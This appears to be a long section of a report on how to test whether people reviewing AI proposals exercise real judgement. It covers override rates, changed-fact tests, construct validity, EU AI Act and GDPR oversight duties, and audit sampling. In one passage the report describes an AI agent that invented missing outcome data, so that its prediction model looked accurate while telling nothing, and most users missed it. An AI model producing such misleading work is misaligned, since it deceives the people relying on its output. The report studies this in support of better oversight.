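Decision time is the easiest measure to record. Nobody can read a ten-page file in three seconds, so an officer who confirms a refusal that quickly has not read it, unless she opened it earlier. A long pause is weak evidence that she read it, since she may have been on the phone. Moderately quick decisions are also hard to interpret. In the model that Scholten and colleagues use, people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and strong evidence gets them there faster, so an experienced officer may be quick because the case is clear.

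A tester can also put each document behind a click and record which ones people open. A bank statement that an officer never opened can't have affected her directly, although she may have learned what was in it from the AI's summary. People may open a document without reading it, and the extra click may discourage them from looking at something they would have read on paper. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, participants reported whether they based each decision on the AI's verdict, its certainty, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. A tester could compare such reports with a record of clicks to find anyone who claimed to rely on evidence they had never opened.

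Eye tracking comes closer to measuring whether someone has read something, but people can look straight at a thing without noticing it. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't report seeing it, and 12 of those had looked directly at it. Eye tracking can therefore show that a radiologist never looked at part of a scan, but not that she took in what she looked at.

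Asking people to think aloud reveals more about what they are thinking. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and six colleagues recorded 20 professionals talking as they used an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. The agent tended to invent this information from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model looked very accurate but gave no information about who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of them noticed it.

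The recordings help to explain why. One designer said that because he didn't know what to do, he would let the AI do it, which is direct evidence of deference. Another participant read the output carefully and would have looked diligent in a time log, but she said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". In a later task without AI, none of the participants noticed that a passage interpreting the reported correlations failed to say they were close to zero. To find the error, they had to compare the text with the numbers.

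A tester can't conclude that an unspoken fact played no part, because experts often recognise a familiar problem without putting it into words. What testers ask people to say can also affect their performance. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud didn't change how well people performed, while having to explain their thinking improved it. The protocol in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) required physicians both to think out loud and to explain their reasoning to the researcher shadowing them. That may produce more detailed recordings, but the physicians may also have reasoned more carefully than they would on a ward.

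### The reasons people give afterwards

Asking people why they accepted a proposal is simple, but it may not reveal their actual reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't answer such questions by looking inward. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it hadn't.

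Nisbett and Nancy Bellows combined this approach with a changed-fact test in the same year. Participants read about a job applicant and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, and asked participants how much each had influenced them. Except in ratings of intelligence, participants' reports bore little relation to the facts' real effects. The reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had not rated the applicant. Participants seemed to be reporting what would plausibly influence someone.

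Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted everyone who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

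The researchers call this choice blindness, and it also occurs with moral opinions. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a survey that 160 people had just completed. When people reread their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

Critics have replied to both lines of research. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants in many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on had seen only one version of the situation. They could not know how they would have responded to another, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether they knew what they were thinking. An analyst asked whether an AI influenced her has the same problem, since she never saw what she would have done without it. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argue that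 the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair that seemed no worse than the last, they would usually end up with the rightmost pair without choosing it for its position.

To test whether better questions would help, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps after this interview, compared with about a third without it. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the face as well as their awareness of their reasons. Either way, people's accounts can improve a great deal if someone asks about particulars soon after the decision. This fits Ericsson and Herbert Simon's view that people are much better at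 reporting what they are paying attention to at the time than at explaining later why they did something.

A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of why someone made a decision, particularly when an AI supplied the words, as it did for the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments. But an explanation implies a prediction that the tester can check. If an officer says she refused a loan because of the missed payments, she should be more willing to approve a similar application without them. The tester can give her several such applications, mixed in with others, while the AI still recommends refusing them. If she refuses those too, but approves them when the AI recommends approval, the missed payments probably did not decide the case.

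## Whether the measures capture judgement

A loan officer may respond to every relevant fact in a file, yet follow the AI whenever the facts are unclear and never question whether the bank's lending rule makes sense. A test may rate her judgement as good or poor depending on which of these habits it measures, and that habit may not be what the bank means by judgement. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and their work on construct validity offers a way to check a measure of judgement.

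### Checking a measure without a perfect standard

Researchers have no perfect measure of judgement against which to check a new one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to proceed in such cases. The researcher first sets out a theory of the quality, covering what affects it, what it leads to and how it shows in behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl call these linked claims a nomological network, and some of the claims must concern things that people can observe. The researcher then checks whether scores behave as the theory predicts, and cannot keep defending a test whose predictions repeatedly fail.

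In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. If the scores also match friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and are almost unrelated to their career aims or social class, anxiety is the better explanation.

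This works only if people accept roughly the same theory. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. The three accounts of judgement create the same difficulty. For example, bail judges might score well on a test if they make exceptions for people who missed court because of illness. Someone who thinks judgement means seeing how a rule bears on a case would welcome that test, but someone who thinks it means accurate forecasting would reject it if the exceptions made the forecasts worse.

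*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a measure can fail. It may leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Or the scores may partly reflect something else, called construct-irrelevant variance. Pupils who read poorly will score too low on a history exam written in difficult English, even if they know the history. A measure can have both faults at once. If a bank tests its officers by giving them three minutes to approve or refuse each ten-page application, the test partly measures reading speed, and it leaves out whether the officers would have asked the applicant a question.

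What counts as "something else" depends on the construct being measured. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of a broader mathematical ability. Similarly, an officer's skill in explaining a refusal should not affect a measure of forecasting, but it should count if judgement includes being able to justify a decision.

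Cronbach and Meehl describe a problem with measuring empathy that closely resembles the problem with counting overrides. Psychologists had asked people to observe someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended heavily on how the observers saw people in general, so a high score did not prove that they had understood the person they had observed. An override rate similarly depends on how readily someone disagrees with proposals in general.

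### Defining judgement by the test

A bank could avoid all this by defining judgement as whatever its test measures. This position is called operationalism and comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges all broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant when no established method could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he wrote in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", though he later admitted that this went too far when taken out of context.

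If a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, every measure is automatically valid. A bank that defined judgement as overriding at least 5 per cent of proposals could never find out that its measure was bad, because it would have nothing to compare the measure with.

Bridgman held that two procedures define two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only if the results agree wherever both procedures apply. Measures of reliance on AI can differ depending on whether people answer before they see the proposal, so a report that gives a figure for "reliance" should include the procedure that produced it. According to the encyclopedia, later psychologists kept Bridgman's caution but treated operational definitions as provisional tools they could improve.

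Realists about measurement reject operationalism. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of looking for validity in correlations with other attributes.

An override rate can stay the same while a reviewer's judgement improves. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and overrides 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. After a year of practice, she sees another 100, again with 20 wrong, and overrides 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. Her override rate is 20 per cent both times, although she now catches more errors and rejects fewer correct proposals.

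The realist definition also raises the question of whether judgement is a single quality. If estimating, applying rules and weighing harms are separate abilities, there may be no single quality for an overall score to measure, and a bank would need a separate score for each ability. The definition is also fairly easy to meet, because a score can meet it while mostly reflecting something else. Reading speed could account for nine tenths of the differences between officers on the three-minute test, and the score would still meet the definition if judgement caused some of the rest.

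Messick holds that an interpretation of a score is what can be valid, while Borsboom and colleagues hold that it is the test itself. Messick's view is more convenient for assessing a claim about AI oversight, because the same number can support one conclusion and not another. An agreement rate of 82 per cent shows how often the officer and the AI ended up with the same answer, but it is poor evidence that she deferred to the AI.

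### The main measures and the three accounts

How useful a measure is depends on which account of judgement the tester accepts.

| Measure | Estimating something uncertain | Seeing how a rule bears on a case | Settling what matters and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Weak, because good and bad overrides count the same | Weak, because it doesn't show which fact prompted the override | Weak, because it doesn't show whose priorities decided the case |
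| Weight of advice | Useful if the tester knows how accurate the person and the AI are | Weak, because a person can move for any reason | Partial, because it shows how far the answer moved but not why |
| Discrimination between good and bad advice | Strong where there is ground truth | Partial, if the test includes cases where the usual rule misleads | Weak, because the tester decides what counts as good advice |
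| Effect of a randomised preference | Partial, because following a better forecaster can be sensible | Partial, because it shows influence but not what the person noticed | Useful, because it shows how far the AI settled the choice |
| Response to changed facts | Partial, because people can respond to a fact and still weight it badly | Strong for the facts the tester thought to change | Useful, because many varied cases can reveal a person's priorities |

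No measure is strong in every column. Discrimination between good and bad advice is the best measure for a forecaster, but it is almost useless for the analysts in the farming trial because they were choosing between two defensible methods. Testers therefore need at least two of these measures to make a general claim about judgement, and should narrow the claim if they have only one.

Combining measures can also help rule out habit. If an analyst chooses yield per hectare whatever the agent favours, the tester can change the cooperative's circumstances, say from a shortage of land to a shortage of money, and see whether her choice changes.

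### Scores that reward contrariness

People who disagree with the AI regardless of what it proposes get the best scores on several measures of independence, though independence is often taken as a sign of judgement. The table continues the example of 100 yes-or-no proposals, 20 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong proposals overridden | Right proposals overridden | Difference in percentage points |
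|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the cases | 20% | 60% | 10% | 50 |

A manager who looked only at the first two columns would rate the reviewer who overrides everything highest. The last column corrects this, and only the reviewer who reads the cases scores above zero there. Adding the two relative reliance rates makes the same correction.

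Accuracy doesn't always solve the problem, because the result depends on how many errors the tester plants. If *e* is the share of wrong proposals, the contrarian is right in a share *e* of cases, and the careful reader is right in

0.6*e* + 0.9(1 − *e*) = 0.9 − 0.3*e*

The contrarian comes out ahead once *e* exceeds about 0.69, as it did in the last block of the heart-sound experiment.

Contrarians can distort a randomised test in the other direction. If half of a group always chooses the option the AI favours and the other half always chooses the opposite, 50 per cent will choose option A whichever option the AI favours. The measured effect is zero, although the AI's preference has determined every choice. The tester can detect this by having each person make several decisions. Over ten choices, someone who ignores the AI will match it about five times, while the followers will match it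 ten times and the contrarians never.

A test that changes the facts but keeps the AI's proposal the same gives contrarians no such advantage. A contrarian officer approves every application that the AI recommends refusing, with or without the bank's error, so the test shows no response to the error. But unless the test also includes irrelevant changes, such as a different first name, an officer who changes her mind at any new detail can score well.

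### What a fixed list of answers leaves out

All five measures start from a question and a set of answers that someone else has chosen. Professionals sometimes show their judgement by rejecting the question or the answers. Koutsikouri and colleagues list "Are the categories right?" among the questions that people guided by judgement ask. An analyst might tell the farming cooperative's board that productivity is the wrong test because farmers join the advisory service mainly to avoid losing a whole crop in a bad year. If a trial records only "expand" or "end", her objection is either left out or treated as missing data.

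A bail judge might also see an option that isn't listed. If she learns that an arrestee missed court because he had no transport, she could arrange a lift or a phone reminder, but still have to record a signature bond. If the system had recommended that bond, her record would look the same as that of a judge who followed the recommendation without thinking.

The aim can also change. Koutsikouri and colleagues draw on the idea of "wicked problems", which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. In such problems, it is unclear where the problem begins and ends or what the ultimate goal is. For example, a doctor might be comparing two treatments by survival rate when the patient explains that she cares more about being at home for her daughter's wedding. If the doctor then chooses the treatment with the lower survival rate, a test scored by survival counts that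 choice as an error.

Judgement also includes answering for the decision. *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* (Howarth, 2026) includes "justificatory agency" in what institutions should preserve when they delegate work to AI, alongside people's ability to interpret and supervise. An officer who would defend a refusal to the applicant in person has taken a responsibility that an officer who would blame the software has not, even if both click the same button.

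These omissions are large, but they are cases of underrepresentation, which a tester can reduce by building a wider test. Allowing "I don't know", as Marcoccia and colleagues did, is a small step towards that. A more ambitious test could give analysts 20 briefs, ten of them sound and ten with a fault in the question itself, such as a goal that the client's own documents contradict. The score would have to count both the faulty briefs they challenged and the sound ones they challenged needlessly, or analysts could again score well just by being contrary. To test whether people will answer for their decisions, someone could raise the best objection to each decision and note whether they can respond to it, concede it, or only repeat the AI's reasoning.

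### The case against measuring judgement

Some critics believe that no such extension will be enough. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with simple pattern matching, and was startled by how readily people confided in it. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his 1976 book of the same name, in which he distinguishes deciding from choosing. He treats deciding as a computation that someone could program, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

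In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers may reach "correct" judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also worried that people have no basis for challenging a machine's output if nobody is responsible for it.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the calculation that computers do so well. He argues that judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the calculations describe, so that the person cares whether a description is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. Two officers could give identical answers to every question on a test, one because she is committed to getting each applicant's case right and the other because she has learned which answers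 the bank accepts.

*Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought* (Parsons, 2026) cites Harold Nelson and Erik Stolterman, who hold that designers use judgement to arrive at an "ultimate particular", a concrete result for one situation that no method can guarantee. It also cites Joseph Dunne's account of professional judgement as a practical competence for situations that are hard to reduce to algorithms.

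In another example, from law, Lucy discusses a program that used patterns of words to predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, with an average accuracy of 79 per cent. A program can match a court's verdicts without weighing any legal arguments. Lucy calls the push for algorithmic judges "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one", because he thinks it would replace adjudication with something else.

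These arguments give serious reason to doubt that the measures capture judgement. To score a decision, a tester must decide in advance which facts matter, which options are available and what a good result would be. If judgement largely means deciding those things for the case at hand, the tester has already done the judging, and the score measures how closely the person agrees with the tester. Averaging over many cases makes this worse because the tester has to treat the cases as alike, and the person with the best judgement may be the one who sees that a particular case is different.

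### From "no rule" to "no test"

The argument refutes the claim that a score captures everything in judgement, but it doesn't show that judgement is undetectable. A rule for producing good judgement would have to cover every situation, like the ideal code that Cardozo imagined, whereas a test needs only some situations in which people who know the field agree about what a competent person should notice. A tester doesn't need a rule for every possible excuse to check whether a loan officer notices that the bank caused the missed payments.

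To rule out all tests, the critics would need the stronger claim that competent people never agree that someone has missed something important. Appeal courts and medical case reviews depend on such agreement and often reach it.

Kant's regress returns when the tester scores the answers. A marking scheme can't settle by itself whether an unexpected answer shows insight or confusion, so the marker has to use judgement too. This makes open-ended tests slow and noisy, but they can still be useful because the tester can have two people mark each answer separately and check how often they agree.

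Passing a test also doesn't prove that a person used judgement. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no cases has about one chance in a million of getting them all right (1 in 2<sup>20</sup>), but someone who had memorised the answers would also pass. Testing them on new cases would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal that someone was using a simple rule that happens to work for all cases of that kind.

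The commitment Smith describes is harder to observe, but it should affect what a person does. If it never changed what a judge did, it could make no difference to the people who appear before her. Someone who cares whether a description is true will sometimes check it when nobody is watching, or report her own mistake even when doing so harms her. Observers might see this over several years of work, but rarely in a single decision.

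Weizenbaum's argument is about what computers ought to do, so no test score could refute it. But it depends on the assumption that people decide on better grounds than machines do, and whether a given person does is partly a factual question. A judge who copies the machine's recommendation has decided on the machine's grounds. Changing the facts of a case is one way to find out what grounds a person used.

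Parsons, for his part, describes judgement as "irreducible to rules, metrics, or explanations alone" and then lists eight kinds of it, each with traces that an observer could find:

- *Initiating* is deciding whether to involve AI at all. A writer who drafts before prompting leaves evidence of it.
- *Bounding* is setting the scope of what the AI may propose, for instance by stating criteria and exclusions in the prompt.
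- *Stabilizing* is deciding which suggestions become fixed assumptions. People may mark some as provisional.
- *Scrutinizing* is deciding what to check, and how. Requests for sources or counterexamples are traces of it.
- *Integrating* is reshaping the AI's output to fit the work, which shows in rewriting and partial use.
- *Limiting* is keeping some matters away from the AI, such as the final evaluation.
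- *Revising* is following a changed assumption through everything that depends on it.
- *Owning* is deciding which claims to stand behind, perhaps by adding a justification before sharing them.

Parsons suggests looking for these traces in prompt histories, successive versions of documents and interviews. His paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether people who leave more traces decide better. Traces can also mislead, because one analyst may ask for counterexamples out of habit and ignore the answers, while another may think of her own and type nothing. Still, several kinds of trace cover what the five main measures miss, so they give testers somewhere to look for judgement, even though Parsons doubts that metrics can capture it.

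### When simple formulas match the experts

People who think judgement is measurable can point to decades of research in which experts took such tests and did badly. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, who developed construct validity with Cronbach, compared clinicians' forecasts with those from formulas on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. He found that the formulas usually did as well or better. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, the experts were in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

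The formulas didn't have to be sophisticated. In a 1979 paper, the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a study in which people predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Giving all ten facts equal weight produced a correlation of 0.60. The people making these predictions were graduate students, but Dawes reported similar results from clinical psychologists trying to tell psychosis from neurosis. The lens model studies suggest that formulas do better partly because they are consistent.

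This research gives good reason not to take an expert's judgement on trust, but it covers only part of what the critics have in mind. In these studies someone had already chosen the outcome to predict, and usually the facts to predict it from. Dawes emphasised that people are needed to decide what to look for, even if a formula then combines the facts better than they can. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula's prediction.

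There is good reason to let people override a formula if they can recognise "broken legs", Meehl's term for rare facts that the formula leaves out but that should change its prediction. Meehl suspected that clinicians see far more broken legs than there are, and a tester can check this by comparing the results with and without the overrides. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the algorithm, so most of their exceptions probably weren't broken legs. The Dane County judge, however, may have done better than the formula. The value of the final human decision evidently varies between courts, which is a reason to measure it in each one.

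Critics can't claim that no test could ever detect a certain kind of human judgement and also use that judgement as a reason to give people the final say. A bank that gave its officers the final say on these grounds couldn't tell which officers had this judgement, or whether applicants benefited from it. It could use the same argument to give the final say to anyone else, or to another machine.

An institution may also leave the decision to a person for the sake of accountability. Applicants can question an officer, and a court can hold her responsible, whether or not she forecasts better than the AI. Accountability has its own observable conditions. Howarth argues that human oversight is real only if the person has the authority, competence, time, information and institutional backing to intervene. An officer who loses her bonus each time she delays a case may not meet these conditions,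 even if her judgement is good.

### What would validate a measure

Measures of judgement, like many other psychological measures, lack good evidence of validity. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl's approach suggests four checks for a measure of AI-assisted human judgement.

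**A measure of judgement should separate experts from novices.** If experts score no higher than beginners, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory behind it, and Cronbach and Meehl note that the failed prediction doesn't show which. Researchers have hardly begun to check this with measures of reliance. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, so sample size is not the obstacle, but nearly all the participants were novices. The trial with analysts and the experiment with physicians both looked at experience and found no clear sign that it protected people from the AI's influence. Perhaps the measures missed the experts' skill, or perhaps experience doesn't help against a persuasive AI.

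Years of experience are also a poor way to identify experts, since formulas often outperformed experienced clinicians. A record of good decisions would be better. Where none exists, a tester can start with colleagues' opinions of who has good judgement and later replace them with a better measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this happened with temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, but thermometers proved so much more consistent that they replaced touch as the standard.

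**A measure of judgement should agree with a different method.** For example, officers who reject planted errors should also respond to changed facts when they take that test some months later. The two methods must be truly different, because a switch fraction and a measure of over-reliance calculated from the same answers will partly agree through arithmetic alone. There must also be a reason to expect agreement, since matching numbers are not enough. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Researchers have rarely made such comparisons. Raees and Papangelis report little research on whether the existing measures are valid across different fields, and they suggest giving similar people different tasks to see whether the measures produce similar results.

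To check that a test measures judgement rather than speed or obstinacy, the tester can time people on a simple clerical task and see how often they reject advice on unrelated questions, then check that neither result explains their scores. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. If a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of the reliable differences in scores come from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a creative task, creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36 per cent, so its share is between 36 and 84 per cent. A tester could do the same calculation with obstinacy in place of arithmetic and performance on new cases in place of the creative task. So far,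 researchers have mostly separated reliance from trust. Raees and Papangelis note that people's ratings of how much they trust an AI don't necessarily reveal whether they rely on it appropriately.

**It predicts performance on new cases.** The best example is the mid-Atlantic bail study, in which judges' earlier results predicted their later ones, at least for the same kind of case in the same court. A stricter test would use a different kind of case or a different AI, because someone who had only learned how one system behaves would lose their advantage.

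A tester can also try to change the quality being measured and see whether the score changes too, which is closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. Anthropic's test offers a small example, in which refusals dropped late in the sessions, if tiredness lowered people's attention. Training is a more demanding check. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that coaching is evidence for a test if it also improves pupils' schoolwork, and evidence against it if only their scores improve. A hospital could train half its radiologists to spot planted errors and then compare how many real errors each half catches. If the trained half did better only on planted errors, the test would mostly measure familiarity with them.

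## Checking human oversight in working institutions

Institutions already have some legal duties that depend on whether a person really took part in a decision, so they can't wait for a fully validated measure of judgement. An auditor has to decide what observable evidence would show whether the legal standard was met, then collect it in a workplace where decisions affect real people.

### What the law requires

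Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that banks use to assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

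These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

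Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Technical standards should supply more detail, and the European Commission says that providers who follow them will be presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. As adopted, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, as a refused loan does. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A proposal from November 2025 would reword the article, so an auditor should check the current text.

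European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A token gesture does not count as human involvement. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility. A partly automated decision can therefore carry much the same risk of discrimination as a fully automated one.

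In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

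The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". A near-perfect match between low scores and refusals is some evidence of strong reliance, but a better test would be to give officers copies of the same files with a different score, or with none. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, offers cautious practical advice for doubtful cases, though not a legal interpretation. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it decided alone.

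| Legal requirement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The person can notice malfunctions | They reject planted errors without rejecting many sound proposals |
| The person is aware of automation bias | Training records show awareness, but only decisions with and without the proposal show how much they rely on it |
| The person can override the system | They can complete an override in an ordinary shift, without a penalty |
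| The person has competence, authority and support | They do well on test cases, can change the result and have time to read the file |
| The decision is not solely automated | They consider the file, and the result sometimes depends on what they find |

### Sampling accepted cases as well as overrides

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess how likely domestic violence is. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers accepted what it recommended 95 per cent of the time. An auditor has to examine individual cases to learn more than such a figure can show. Any errors that reviewers missed are among the cases they accepted, although overrides are easier to study because they often come with written reasons.

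Suppose a bank's officers decided 10,000 loan applications last year, accepting the AI's proposal in 9,700 and overriding it in 300. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 12 overrides, so the auditor draws 300 accepted cases and 100 overrides. A panel checks each proposal against the file without knowing what the officer decided. It counts only errors it can confirm from the file, such as counting a debt that belongs to someone else.

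The panel finds that 20 of the 100 overrides it reviewed corrected an error, which suggests about 60 corrections among all 300 overrides. It finds no errors in its sample of 300 accepted cases. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 1 per cent, or 97 missed errors among the 9,700 accepted cases. The officers may therefore have caught anywhere from 38 per cent of the errors (60 of 157) to all of them.

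The EDPS also warns that a wrong decision may already have done harm by the time anyone reviews it, and that errors outside the sample may never be found. It recommends sampling more of the high-risk and uncertain cases and including different groups of people. An auditor who does this has to weight the results to account for each case's chance of selection, or the overall estimates will be wrong. If the panel finds an error, the bank should reopen the case.

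The bank also has to keep the necessary records. Under the AI Act, organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose half the year's logs before an annual audit.

### Deciding cases again without the proposal

Next, the auditor takes a fresh random sample of 400 old applications and gives them to officers who haven't seen them. Only half of the files, chosen at random, include the AI's proposal. The other half must also leave out the AI's summary of the applicant, so the officers need the original documents.

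Suppose the new decisions match the AI's proposal in 97 per cent of the cases where officers saw it and in 88 per cent of those where they didn't. Seeing the proposal then raised agreement by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and cut disagreement by about three quarters, from 12 per cent to 3 per cent.

The unaided decisions can be compared more fairly with those of the group that sees the proposal than with last year's decisions. Using last year's would be simpler, but it would mix the effect of the proposal with other differences. For example, officers may be more careful during an audit than in their ordinary work, and both groups are equally aware of the audit.

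For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS also suggests recording first answers, which would give the auditor continuous data between audits.

### Planting errors

If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, 1,000 cases contain about 10 errors. If officers catch 6 of them, the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. An auditor can plant errors to get a larger sample.

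Airports test screeners' attention with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions, to keep them alert and to collect data on their attention.

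Suppose the bank plants 20 errors and its officers catch 12. Their catch rate is 60 per cent, but another 20 errors might have given a different figure. One common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 12 of 20 errors caught, the interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. With 60 of 100, it would run from about 50 to 69 per cent.

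The formula assumes that the results are independent, but some officers are better than others. If each officer sees *m* planted errors, the auditor should divide *n* by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* measures how alike one officer's results are. If ten officers see ten errors each and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 100 results are worth only about 53 independent ones. It would be better to test more officers with fewer errors each.

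The planted errors should resemble the AI's own, such as a proposal that counts the same debt twice. Adding 20 errors to 1,000 cases that already contain about 10 could make officers unusually alert, so the auditor should spread the planted errors over several months.

### Protecting applicants, patients and staff

An airport can add a fake weapon to a real passenger's X-ray because the passenger will usually suffer no more than a short delay. But if a hospital tells a radiologist that a real patient's scan is clear when it shows a tumour, the patient's treatment could start too late. The best argument for planting errors is that an untested safeguard exposes patients to every error it misses, but this does not justify putting a patient at risk when safer test material is available.

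Invented cases are the safest for testing staff, followed by old cases with known outcomes and identifying details removed. Staff can receive these cases in their normal queue, as long as the software stops decisions on them from taking effect. The institution also has to keep them out of its statistics and the AI's training data. Putting false facts into a real applicant's record would conflict with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

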